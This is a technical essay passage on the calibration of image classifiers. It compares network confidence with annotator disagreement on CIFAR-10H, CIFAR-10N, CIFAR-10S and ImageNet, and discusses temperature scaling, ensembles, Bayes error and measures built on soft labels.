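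Larger studies have used ImageNet. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 models and found that some of the newest at the time were both accurate and well calibrated. The best were Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, which do not use convolutions. By contrast, Guo and colleagues had reported in 2017 that more accurate networks tended to be worse calibrated.

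More pretraining data did not explain the improvement. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet-based model pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the models' ECEs were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but worse calibrated, which is consistent with the view that fitting the labels too closely causes overconfidence.

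Some newer models are underconfident, meaning that their accuracy is higher than their confidence. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this on ImageNet for ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the Vision Transformer's to 2.1%.

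Underconfidence can help when images change, because accuracy then usually falls faster than confidence. The newer models' ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points lower on ImageNet-V2, a test set of newly collected photographs, than on the original test images, while the older models' ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher. Temperature scaling can remove this advantage. It raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points on the two most severe levels of image corruption.

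These results would be stronger evidence that certainty on training images is harmless if we knew that the newer models were certain of their training images, but Hekler and colleagues did not measure this. They list heavy data augmentation and regularisation among the possible causes of the underconfidence, and both can stop a network from fitting its one-hot targets completely. The newer models may therefore do well on new images because their training kept them from becoming nearly certain of the training images.

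Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned several of the networks on datasets of breast ultrasound, chest X-ray, skin and retinal images, the smallest of which had only 780 images. When they corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose along with the error rate, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the models' robustness on ImageNet came from their training, particularly on huge numbers of similar images, and not from their design. Minderer and colleagues had suspected that design was a major cause.

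*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) found that overconfidence on new data can follow directly from fitting the training data. It studied models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images and estimate their own error at each pixel. When the researchers trained the confidence estimator to the minimum of its loss, it was well calibrated on training frames but overconfident on new ones. This is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because reconstruction errors are not class labels.

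In models that connect images with text, confidence depends heavily on how it is calculated. CLIP and SigLIP classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that their raw similarity scores give nearly equal probabilities to all classes, so the models are badly underconfident until a temperature corrects the scale. *M-PFT* (2026) found that most methods for tuning the descriptions on labelled images left the models underconfident on the classes used for tuning. When applied to one of these methods, M-PFT's remedy lowered the ECE on a dataset of flowers from 5.15% to 3.10%.

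Large pretrained models can also be extremely overconfident. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gives written answers to questions about images, on 2,000 questions. Its average confidence was 0.999, but its accuracy was only 55.6%. Part of this gap may come from calculating confidence from the word probabilities of very short answers. The confidence was almost the same for every answer, so nobody could use it to identify the wrong ones.

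### What several networks can reveal together

A group of networks may be uncertain as a whole even if each network is certain. In the experiment with cats and objects described earlier, the uncertainty in the training labels reappeared as a mixture of answers on test images. Nakkiran and Bansal give another example, in which 30% of the dogs in CIFAR-10's training set are mislabeled as cats. A ResNet that fits all these labels also classifies about 30% of the dogs in the test set as cats, while its predictions for other classes hardly change.

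Suppose someone trains ten such networks, and each is certain that a different 30% of the test dogs are cats. For a typical dog, about seven networks predict dog and three predict cat, so their average prediction is 70% dog and 30% cat, even though each network is certain. But if all ten networks make the same mistakes, their average is as certain as any one of them. We can't tell which will happen from a single network's 30% error rate.

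In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang and colleagues (2021) proved that the average test error of networks from the same training procedure equals the average rate at which two of them disagree, if their ensemble is class-wise calibrated. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the predictions of many such networks. It is class-wise calibrated if, for every class k and every probability q, a share q of the images to which it gives class k a probability of q have the label k. When this holds, one could estimate the error rate on new images without any labels by measuring how often the networks disagree.

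The dogs show why. Suppose the test labels contain the same noise as the training labels, so that 70% of the dogs have the label dog and 30% have the label cat, and each network's answers vary at random in the same proportions. A network's answer differs from the label with probability

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

Two networks disagree with each other with the same probability, 0.42, because a second network's answer has the same distribution as the label.

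If the test labels are correct instead, the equality fails, because each network is wrong on 30% of the dogs but two networks still disagree on 42% of them. The ensemble is no longer calibrated, because it gives dog a probability of 0.7 when all of these images are labelled dog.

The theorem is useful because ensembles are often well calibrated in practice, as the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes. But Kirsch and Gal found in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as its members disagree more, which is when an error estimate would be most valuable. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, and the method was attractive because it didn't need them.

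The same kind of calibration explains why repeated training runs score differently on a test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) proves that this variation is unavoidable if the ensemble is class-wise calibrated. Networks that split 70/30 on an image cannot all be right about it, so some runs will score higher than others by chance. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), which used 10,000 training runs, averaging each network's predictions over altered copies of a test image reduced the variation between runs but made calibration worse.

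Ensembles also perform relatively well on corrupted images. *BatchEnsemble* (2020) describes earlier tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in which plain ensembles had better accuracy and ECE than temperature scaling and several other methods. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) closely reproduced the earlier results for ensembles of four ResNet-18 networks.

An ensemble takes several times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and anyone who uses only one of its networks can't use disagreement as a warning. The networks also learn from the same labels, so they can all be certain of the same answer for a new image that people would disagree about. They agree almost completely on the training images, as in the random-label experiments, so comparing their answers is almost no help in finding which of those images are ambiguous.

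### Would another person choose the same label?

The main objection to this view is that a classifier can predict the recorded label accurately without predicting whether other people would have chosen it. For the 60/30/10 image, 0.999 is a good estimate of the probability that the recorded label is cat, but it is about 40 percentage points too high for the probability that the next annotator will choose cat.

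Defenders of the view can reply that nobody needs the network's predictions on its training images, since someone who wants to know how people would label those images can ask more people to label them. In use, the network's confidence matters on new images, where average calibration is often good and temperature scaling can usually improve it.

But good average calibration can hide large errors on a small group of images. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a model can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, so a model that is underconfident on average may still be too sure of some images. The usual calibration measures also assume that a prediction is correct if it matches a single label, and *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) questions this assumption.

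Suppose a test set has 950 clear images and 50 on which people split 60/40, and the recorded label is always the more popular one. A network that gives every recorded label a probability of 0.999 has an ECE of only 0.1%. A new annotator would agree with the network on about 980 of the 1,000 images, so its confidence is only 1.9 percentage points too high on average, but 39.9 points too high on the 50 ambiguous images.

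This would hardly matter for sorting holiday photographs, but it matters more if people use confidence to decide which images need a second look. Minderer and colleagues give the example of a medical system that passes low-confidence images to a doctor. If that system used the network above, the doctor would see none of the 50 ambiguous images. Temperature scaling could not help, because the network is equally confident on all 1,000 images, so any temperature that lowered its confidence to 0.6 on the ambiguous images would do the same on the clear ones.

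## How uncertain the labels of real images are

People are sure about most CIFAR-10 images, but much less sure than a network that always gives one class a probability of 0.999. On the test images, the votes of about 51 annotators per image have an average entropy of 0.17 nats. At most two annotators disagree with the rest on at least two thirds of the images, while roughly one image in 50 is as ambiguous as the 60/30/10 example. Careless clicks probably inflate the average entropy. The votes also measure what people see in a tiny picture, which can differ from what was actually photographed.

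### How researchers measure it

Gala describes several ways to estimate how uncertain labels are. Researchers can ask several people to label the same image, ask one person how sure they are, or record signs of hesitation such as the time taken. They can also compare labels with a more reliable source, such as a biopsy for a medical image. This finds wrong labels, but it doesn't show which correct labels were hard to choose. When a dermatologist checked 504 images from a skin-disease dataset, 3.4% had the wrong label, and another 19.2% didn't show enough to settle the diagnosis.

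When an image has repeated votes, the estimate of its label's uncertainty is the entropy of the vote shares. If all dissenters choose the same class, the entropy of 51 votes is 0.10 nats with one dissenter, 0.17 with two, 0.32 with five and 0.49 with ten.

### CIFAR-10H: 51 votes per image

CIFAR-10H covers all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Peterson and colleagues recruited 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, give the fullest account of the procedure:

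- Each person practised on three blocks of 20 training images and had to repeat any block on which they scored below 75%.
- They then labelled 200 test images, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten class names arranged around the picture. The order of the names varied from person to person.
- The instructions asked for answers "as quickly and accurately as possible", with no time limit.
- After every 20 images came an unmistakable one as an attention check. The researchers discarded the answers of 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks.
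- The session took about 15 minutes and paid $1.50.

The remaining 2,557 people gave 200 answers each, for a total of 511,400 judgments, or between 47 and 63 per image. On average they chose the recorded label 95% of the time, but the figure for individual images ranged from 0% to 100%. An image at 0% either has the wrong label or is very misleading.

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports that annotators were unanimous on 3,565 of the images. The average entropy of the votes was 0.17 nats, or 7.5% of the maximum, which is small but far from zero. This average is an estimate of the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which Yi and colleagues argued about but did not measure.

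Most of the images on which people disagreed had an entropy well below the average, which with 51 votes means that one or two people chose a different label from the rest. Together, these images and the unanimous ones make up at least 68% of the test set. This is consistent with Peterson and colleagues' finding that about 30% of the images account for most of the uncertainty.

Battleday and colleagues sorted the images by entropy into low, medium and high bins, which held about 8,800, 1,000 and 200 images. Before calculating the entropies, they added one vote to every class, so even a unanimous image with 51 real votes would have an entropy of 0.74 nats. The limits they print, 0.64, 1 and 1.37, are probably the lower limits of the three bins. They give the range of the low bin as 0 to 0.64, but that would leave it empty, because 0.64 nats is the lowest entropy any image could have after this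 adjustment, that of a unanimous image with 63 votes. If the printed figures are lower limits, an image enters the medium bin when five or six annotators in 51 dissent, and the 60/30/10 image would fall just inside the high bin.

The table puts these estimates together. The entropies are those of the real votes, without the added ones.

| Votes on the image | Share of test images | Entropy (nats) |
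|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 36% | 0 |
| One or two dissenters | at least 32% | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| About three to five dissenters | at most 20% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Medium bin | about 10% | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| High bin | about 2% | 0.9 or more |

When people disagree about an image's label, they most often confuse cats with dogs, deer with horses, and automobiles with trucks. About 77% of the images received votes for no more than two classes.

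### CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-10S

CIFAR-10H covers only the test set. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues collected three new labels for each of the 50,000 training images to make CIFAR-10N. They also used Mechanical Turk, but paid $0.03 for ten images, with a bonus for people who labelled more than average. They did not check answers against the recorded labels, and blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern.

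A single new label differed from the recorded one about 18% of the time, and the majority label of the three annotators differed 9.03% of the time. All three annotators agreed on 60.27% of the images. They chose the recorded label on 59.79% of all images and a different class on 0.48%, or about 240 images. Some of the recorded labels on those 240 images are probably wrong.

The rate of disagreement is much higher than in CIFAR-10H. If three annotators were each right 95% of the time, they would all choose the recorded label on at least 85% of images, but here they did so on only 60%. The training and test images come from the same collection, so the difference must come mostly from the annotators and the procedure. The spread of the errors also suggests carelessness. All three annotators would have matched the recorded label on about 56% of images if the errors had fallen at random, and on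 82% if they had all fallen on the same difficult images. The actual 60% is much closer to the random figure.

CIFAR-10N is a good record of the mistakes that cheap labelling produces, but a poor measure of how ambiguous the images are. The average entropy of its three votes for each image is at least 0.25 nats, well above CIFAR-10H's 0.17.

Neither dataset records how sure each person was. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) gives an extreme example. If every annotator is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another, they will all vote for the first, and the entropy of the votes will be zero, even though the average of their probabilities has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

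Collins and colleagues built CIFAR-10S to record how unsure each person was about an image's label. They chose 1,000 test images, most of them among the most disputed in CIFAR-10H, and recruited 248 people, with about six people labeling each image. Participants named the most probable class and gave it a probability, and could do the same for a second class. Each person also ticked every class that the image definitely did not show. Collins and colleagues then spread any leftover probability over the classes that the person had not ruled out.

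The entropies of these soft labels correlate at 0.60 with those of the CIFAR-10H votes, so the two methods identify broadly the same images as ambiguous. However, Collins and colleagues also asked people to consider how 100 other workers might respond, so some of the stated probabilities may be predictions of other people's votes rather than statements of their own uncertainty. Gala also warns that people's stated confidence is unreliable.

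| Dataset | Images | Annotators per image | Each annotator gives | Top choice matches recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 test images | 47 to 63 | One class | 95% |
| CIFAR-10N | 50,000 training images | 3 | One class | 82% |
| CIFAR-10S | 1,000 test images, mostly disputed | About 6 | Probabilities for one or two classes, and the classes to rule out | 84% |

Collecting stated probabilities takes fewer people per image than collecting clicks on a single label, but more total time. A CIFAR-10S answer, which states probabilities, took a median of 32 seconds, while a CIFAR-10H click on the same images took about 1.8 seconds. At those speeds, six CIFAR-10S answers take 192 seconds per image, and 51 CIFAR-10H clicks take about 92.

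### ImageNet: several objects in one picture

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as the cauliflower and pencil mentioned earlier. Annotators can see both objects but may disagree because they have to choose one answer. If half click "cauliflower" and half click "pencil", the entropy of the votes is 0.69 nats.

Relabelling can avoid this by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each class. For a picture of a cauliflower and a pencil, everyone could then answer yes to both, and neither answer would be uncertain. A softmax classifier can't assign both classes a probability near 1, because its probabilities must add up to 1. At best it can split the probability evenly between them, and its predictive entropy would then be high for a picture that nobody finds unclear.

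Some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes also overlap. For example, it has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "missile" and "projectile, missile". A sharper photograph would not help an annotator choose between the classes in either pair, because both names can describe the same object.

Labels also depend on the question annotators answer. ImageNet's original annotators saw a class name with a grid of candidate pictures and selected the ones that showed that class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), which Gala cites, found that people answer significantly differently when they see one picture and choose its class. New labels can therefore differ from the old ones because the question changed, but relabelling also exposes real mistakes. Gala notes that a model's prediction is sometimes more correct than the recorded label.

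### Too few votes and too many slips

Entropy calculated from a few votes is too low on average. Let p be the true shares and p̂ the shares among n votes. The cross-entropy H(p̂, p) equals H(p̂) + D(p̂‖p), and over many samples it averages H(p), because p̂ averages p. Therefore

average of H(p̂) = H(p) − average of D(p̂‖p)

KL divergence is never negative, so the estimate falls short by the average divergence. When every class has a reasonable number of votes, the shortfall is about

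(K − 1) / (2n)

where K is the number of classes that people might choose. For the 60/30/10 image it is about 0.02 nats with 51 votes. With three votes the approximation is poor, but an exact calculation gives an average estimate of 0.53 nats instead of 0.90. In CIFAR-10H as a whole, the correction adds only about 0.01 nats to the average.

The bias also makes it hard to compare images with different numbers of votes. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020) therefore draws 20 votes at random for each image, which makes the comparison fairer but each estimate less accurate.

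An image can get a unanimous vote even if some people would label it differently. If a share s of people would choose another class, all 51 annotators still agree with probability (1 − s)⁵¹. This is 5% when s is 5.7%, so a unanimous image could plausibly have a minority of about 6% and an entropy of 0.22 nats. But this can't be true of all the unanimous images. Only about one in 20 such images would get a unanimous vote, so it would take about 71,000 of them to produce the number of unanimous images observed, and the test set has only 10,000 images.

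Hasty clicks push the estimate the other way, probably by more. Annotators were paid a flat fee and told to be quick. Suppose that one click in 100 lands on a random wrong class by mistake. Then 40% of perfectly clear images would get at least one wrong label from their 51 annotators. The estimated entropy of clear images would average 0.05 nats, more than a quarter of the CIFAR-10H average. If the slip rate is the same for every image, it can't be much higher than 1%, because at 2% only about 36% of images would be unanimous even if all of them were perfectly clear.

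Researchers could test this because TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, distributes CIFAR-10H with every vote, the annotator's ID and the reaction time. They could drop the fastest responses, or the annotators who most often disagree with everyone else, and see how far the average falls.

### What people would say and what the object was

The true uncertainty of an image's label can mean two things. It can mean the share of people who would choose each class if many of them saw the image. It can also mean the share of photographs that show each class, such as a cat, among all those that shrink to similar pixels.

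How people's votes split over an image can differ from how often each label is correct for images that look like it. People might split 60/30/10 over a blurry animal even though 95% of the photographs that look like it show cats, because they overlook a faint clue in the shape of the ears. They can also all make the same mistake, and then their votes are unanimous. In medicine, ten doctors' opinions of a scan show how much doctors disagree, but biopsies on many similar patients are needed to find out how uncertain the disease remains after a scan.

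CIFAR-10's recorded labels are closer to the second meaning. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, point out that the dataset's makers shrank each image after a web search had suggested its label. The label therefore contains information from the full-size photograph and the web page around it. CIFAR-10H's annotators saw only the small version, enlarged to 160×160 pixels, which made its details easier to see but added no information.

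Much of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H comes from this low resolution, which Battleday and colleagues compare to removing information from the image. Sharper photographs would settle many of the disagreements, so they don't show that the original scenes were ambiguous. The labels are still uncertain for a classifier, however, because it also receives only 32×32 pixels.

### The lowest error rate anyone could achieve

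Label uncertainty limits accuracy as well as confidence. The best possible classifier always picks the most probable class, and it is still wrong whenever the label is a different one. Its error rate, which statisticians call the Bayes error, is

average over images of (1 − maxₖ p(k|x))

For the 60/30/10 image this is 40%.

In 2023, Ishida and colleagues proposed estimating this limit for two-class tasks from soft labels. They take the smaller of the two probabilities for each image and average these values over the dataset. The method needs neither a classifier nor the images, which helps when medical images are private.

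Like entropy, this estimate is too low on average when there are few votes. Suppose people split evenly on an image and three of them vote. The smaller share is 0 a quarter of the time and one third otherwise, so it averages 0.25 instead of 0.5. Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate is never too high on average, and they give a much tighter bound on the shortfall than the one from 2023. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 50 votes per image, their bound is 0.28 percentage points if the true limit is at most 0.05%, compared with 55.7 points for the 2023 bound.

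The figure of 0.05% is the test error of a Vision Transformer on this task, or five mistakes in 10,000 images. The lowest possible error estimated from CIFAR-10H's votes is higher, so the Vision Transformer appears to have done better than the best possible classifier. A shortage of votes can't explain this, since it makes the estimate too low. Ushio and colleagues attribute it to the votes and the recorded labels coming from different labelling processes. The Vision Transformer predicts labels that people chose using the original photographs, whereas the votes show how often people disagree about the small versions. If the Vision Transformer's error rate holds for new images, the average uncertainty about the recorded two-class label is at most 0.004 nats.

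For all ten classes, the published figures for CIFAR-10H only give a range. Annotators match the recorded label 95% of the time, so a classifier that always gave that label would disagree with a new annotator about 5% of the time, and the best possible one would do at least as well. A lower limit comes from the average entropy. If a share e of people reject the most popular class, the entropy is largest when they spread evenly over the other nine, which gives

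−e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e) + e ln 9

An average of 0.17 nats therefore requires an average e of at least 2.5%. This means that any classifier would mispredict at least about 2.5% of the votes in CIFAR-10H, though it could have a much lower error rate on the recorded labels.

### How much a near-certain classifier misses

A classifier that gives one class a probability of 0.999 on every image has a predictive entropy of about 0.01 nats. This is about 0.16 nats per image lower, on average, than the entropy of CIFAR-10H's votes. If one click in 100 was a slip, about 0.11 nats of this difference comes from real doubt about what the image shows.

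Annotators disagree even on some images that classifiers label confidently. Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight pretrained networks on CIFAR-10's ordinary labels. The networks' average confidence was above 0.95 on 84% of the test images, yet the annotators' votes on those images had an average entropy of 0.13 nats. All eight networks chose the same class on 5,044 images that divided the annotators. That class was wrong for only eight of those images, so an accuracy score would not show that people disagreed.

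The shortfall is largest on a small part of the dataset. The roughly 1,200 images in the medium and high bins make up 12% of the test set but account for roughly a third to two thirds of the total entropy. On each of the 200 most ambiguous images, a near-certain prediction's entropy is too low by about 0.9 nats or more, over five times the average shortfall.

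## Comparing a classifier's confidence with annotators' disagreement

An ordinary calibration test can't show whether a classifier is uncertain about the right images. It compares confidence with one label per image. If that label is the majority's choice, a classifier that predicts the annotators' votes perfectly can score worse than one that is nearly certain of everything. Drawing the test labels at random from the votes corrects this, but the score is still an average over many images. Finding the missing uncertainty requires comparing the classifier's predicted probabilities with the distribution of votes on each image, and different measures of the difference can still rank classifiers differently.

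### Voted labels and sampled labels

A hypothetical test set has two classes and 1,000 images, 100 of them ambiguous. Annotators split 60/40 on each ambiguous image and agree on the rest. A classifier always picks the voted label with a confidence of 0.99. Its ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) is 0.01 against the voted labels. Against sampled labels, each the choice of one random annotator, it is right on about 960 images and its ECE is 0.03. On each ambiguous image, however, its confidence is 0.39 higher than the share of annotators who chose the voted label.

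The table compares this classifier with two others that make the same choices, ignoring chance variation in the sampled labels.

| Confidence | ECE, voted labels | ECE, sampled labels | Gap on each ambiguous image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on every image | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| 0.96 on every image | 0.04 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 on clear images, 0.6 on ambiguous ones | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier in the last row is ideal, but it scores worse than the first with voted labels and better only with sampled ones. Neither kind of label distinguishes it from the classifier that outputs 0.96 for every image.

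Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that expected calibration error (ECE) is the wrong measure for data on which people disagree. They start from the premise that a classifier that predicts the human distribution should count as perfectly calibrated. Such an "oracle" always picks the majority class, so its accuracy is 1, but its average confidence is below 1 whenever people disagree, which makes its ECE greater than zero. Lowering its ECE would require predictions that differ from the human distribution.

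They showed this on ChaosNLI, a language dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The oracle had an ECE of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary language model fine-tuned for the task, had 0.14. ChaosNLI's makers chose sentences because they had divided earlier annotators, so the problem is larger there than on most data.

On CIFAR-10H, the oracle's ECE against voted labels is the average share of annotators who reject the most popular class, which is between about 2.5% and 5% based on the figures in the previous section. The 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues corrected with temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.83% on CIFAR-10's recorded labels. By this test, the network would look much better calibrated than a perfect predictor of the votes.

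In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues keep ECE but change the labels. They draw a label for each image from its votes, calculate the ECE, and average the result over 100 draws. In their view, this measures the overconfidence a user would meet in practice, where each case comes with one person's label. It also answers the objection about the oracle, whose ECE is now close to zero. But Baan and colleagues also want calibration to hold for each item separately, and the classifier whose confidence is always 0.96 shows that ECE on sampled labels cannot test this.

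### Why voted labels give too low a temperature

The choice of labels also matters when correcting a classifier's confidence. Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset with three clusters of points in a plane. The labels in the two outer clusters are certain, while annotators split 70/30 on the middle cluster. They trained a small network on the voted labels, then fitted a temperature on held-out points, also with voted labels.

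Temperature scaling lowered the ECE against voted labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against sampled labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. Two other standard corrections, Platt scaling and histogram binning, also lowered the ECE against voted labels and raised the ECE against sampled labels to about 9.7%. If the three clusters are equally large, a network that was completely certain of every voted label would have an ECE of 10% against sampled labels, so all three corrections came close to the result of complete certainty.

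Their first proposition is that fitting the temperature to voted labels gives a lower value than fitting it to annotator distributions. They assume that the held-out data include a group of ambiguous images with the same voted label, that a share q of annotators would choose this label, and that the network assigns it a probability above q. On these images, lowering the temperature reduces the loss against voted labels, whereas raising it reduces the loss against annotator distributions until the network's probability falls to q.

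A shorter argument gives the same result without the assumption about q. Let c be the voted class of an image, and suppose it has the highest logit. At temperature T, the cross-entropy against the annotator distribution exceeds the cross-entropy against the voted label by

Σₖ pₖ (z_c − zₖ) / T

where pₖ is the share of annotators who chose class k. This term is positive if anyone dissents, and it shrinks as T rises. The loss on voted labels has at most one minimum in T, so adding the term moves the best temperature upwards.

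On the 1,000 images, the classifier with a confidence of 0.99 is right about every voted label, so the loss on those labels keeps falling as T approaches zero, and temperature scaling fitted to them would make the classifier completely certain. Fitting the temperature to the annotators' votes instead gives about 1.45, which lowers the confidence to 0.96 on every image. The result is the second classifier in the table, which has an ECE of zero against sampled labels but nearly the same error as before on the ambiguous images.

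The second proposition of Tao and colleagues assumes that a network's confidence does not depend on how much annotators disagree, and that the majority share falls as the entropy of the votes rises. The gap between confidence and majority share then grows with entropy, but only on images where confidence is above the majority share. A confidence of 0.9 is 0.1 too low on a unanimous image and exactly right on an image with a 90% majority, so the gap between those two images shrinks as entropy rises.

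Real networks are also somewhat less confident about images that annotators disagree on, which violates the first assumption. This lower confidence would slow the growth of the gap, although Tao and colleagues suggest that the gap would grow even faster. In their experiments, the assumption was close enough to true that the average gap still rose steadily with annotator entropy after temperature scaling on voted labels, in all three combinations of dataset and network that they plotted.

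### Correcting a trained network with annotators' votes

The remedy that Tao and colleagues propose is to keep the trained network and refit only the correction, using the votes as the target. They tested several corrections, which differ in how much they can change:

- **Soft-label temperature scaling** fits one temperature to the annotator distributions.
- **Monte Carlo temperature scaling** fits it to votes drawn at random, with as few as one per image.
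- **Vector scaling** uses a separate temperature for each class, and **soft Platt scaling** uses a weight and a constant for each class.
- **Dirichlet-Soft** makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old logits plus a constant. With ten classes it has 110 adjustable numbers, so it can learn, for example, to leave some probability for dog when the network says cat.
- **Soft isotonic regression** replaces the network's confidence with a rising step function, fitted to the share of annotators who chose the predicted class.
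- **Label-smooth temperature scaling** needs only voted labels and estimates the amount of disagreement from the network's own confidence.

For CIFAR-10H, an existing ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 reached 97.3% accuracy after fine-tuning. The corrections were fitted on 5,000 of the images and tested on the other 5,000. In the table, the ECE is measured against sampled labels. The Brier score is the sum over classes of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the vote shares, and the log loss is the cross-entropy against the votes, in nats. Lower is better for all three.

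| Correction | Fitted to | Temperature | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.97% | 0.120 | 0.692 |
| Temperature scaling | Voted labels | 2.03 | 4.29% | 0.112 | 0.363 |
| A temperature for each image | Voted labels | – | 4.40% | 0.113 | 0.350 |
| Platt scaling | Voted labels | – | 4.29% | 0.112 | 0.372 |
| Dirichlet calibration | Voted labels | – | 4.46% | 0.114 | 0.395 |
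| Soft-label temperature scaling | Vote shares | 3.18 | 1.51% | 0.110 | 0.293 |
| Monte Carlo temperature scaling | One vote per image | 3.14 | 1.45% | 0.111 | 0.296 |
| Vector scaling | Vote shares | – | 1.35% | 0.109 | 0.289 |
| Soft Platt scaling | Vote shares | – | 1.52% | 0.110 | 0.288 |
| Soft isotonic regression | Vote shares | – | 0.72% | 0.115 | 0.340 |
| Dirichlet-Soft | Vote shares | – | 1.25% | 0.109 | 0.271 |
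| Label-smooth temperature scaling | Voted labels and the network's confidence | 3.08 | 1.57% | 0.109 | 0.293 |

The uncorrected network has an ECE of 4.97%, about what complete certainty would produce, since annotators reject the recorded label about 5% of the time. Changing the target reduces the error far more than making the correction more flexible. Dirichlet calibration has 110 parameters in both versions, but its ECE is 4.46% with voted labels and 1.25% with vote shares. For a Vision Transformer, the ECE was 4.48% after ordinary temperature scaling and 0.85% with soft labels.

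One random vote per image is enough to fit a temperature, because the temperature is a single number and the noise in individual votes averages out over thousands of images. Even about 250 images were enough to bring the ECE below 2%. Someone with a small budget could therefore show each held-out image to one randomly chosen person, as long as nobody replaces that person's answer with a consensus label.

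Soft-label temperature scaling cut the ECE by about two thirds compared with ordinary temperature scaling, but it only lowered the Brier score from 0.112 to 0.110. Isotonic regression had the lowest ECE but a worse Brier score than ordinary temperature scaling. The log loss includes the entropy of the annotators' votes, about 0.17 nats, which no classifier can remove. Subtracting it leaves a KL divergence from the annotators of about 0.19 nats for ordinary temperature scaling, 0.12 for the soft-label version and 0.10 for Dirichlet-Soft. Even Dirichlet-Soft, the best of these corrections, therefore still has about half the divergence of ordinary temperature scaling.

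In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) found a similarly small effect on the Brier score for three ResNets trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Temperatures fitted to the votes were 1.26 to 1.32 times those fitted to single labels, but lowered the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003. On ChaosNLI, the score fell by 0.045 to 0.134. Dogah fitted one temperature by log loss and the other by Brier score, so some of the difference may come from the change of loss rather than the change of labels.

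Label-smooth temperature scaling does not use individual votes. It calculates ε, the average probability that the network assigns to labels other than the voted one. Its target then gives the voted label 1 − ε and spreads ε evenly over all K classes, including the voted one. This works if ε happens to be close to the average probability that annotators' disagreement implies for the other labels. The classifier with a confidence of 0.99 on all 1,000 images has an ε of only 0.01, so with two classes its target for the voted label would be 0.995, and the correction would make it more confident.

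The method failed in one of the eight tests by Tao and colleagues. On skin images from the ISIC 2019 dataset, it gave a Vision Transformer a temperature of 3.98, whereas fitting to vote shares gave 2.68. Its ECE was 15.49%, not much better than the 17.04% of ordinary temperature scaling. Those images have no real votes, so the test used votes simulated from a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions. Every image with the same diagnosis therefore had the same underlying uncertainty, so this test cannot show whether a correction finds the ambiguous images within a diagnosis.

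### Measures that use the whole distribution

Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a classifier's probabilities q with the annotators' shares p on each item:

- The entropy gap is H(q) − H(p), which is negative when the classifier is less uncertain than people are.
- The ranking score is the share of items on which the classifier puts all the classes in the same order as the annotators.
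- The distribution error is the total variation distance, ½ Σₖ |qₖ − pₖ|. With two classes, it is just the difference in the probability of either class.

KL divergence, log loss and the Brier score also use the whole distribution. They weight errors differently, so the choice of measure can change which classifier looks better. The next table gives averages for the three classifiers over the 1,000 images, using the absolute value of the entropy gap.

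| Confidence | KL divergence | Brier score | Total variation | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on every image | 0.127 | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.112 |
| 0.96 on every image | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.072 | 0.202 |
| 1 on clear images, 0.6 on ambiguous ones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four measures identify the ideal classifier, which ECE could not do. But lowering the confidence from 0.99 to 0.96 improves the KL divergence and Brier score and worsens the other two. The change moves the prediction 0.03 closer to the votes on 100 images and 0.03 further away on 900. Total variation gets worse because it weights all these changes equally. The Brier score improves because it squares the errors, which gives more weight to the 100 images where the error is large.

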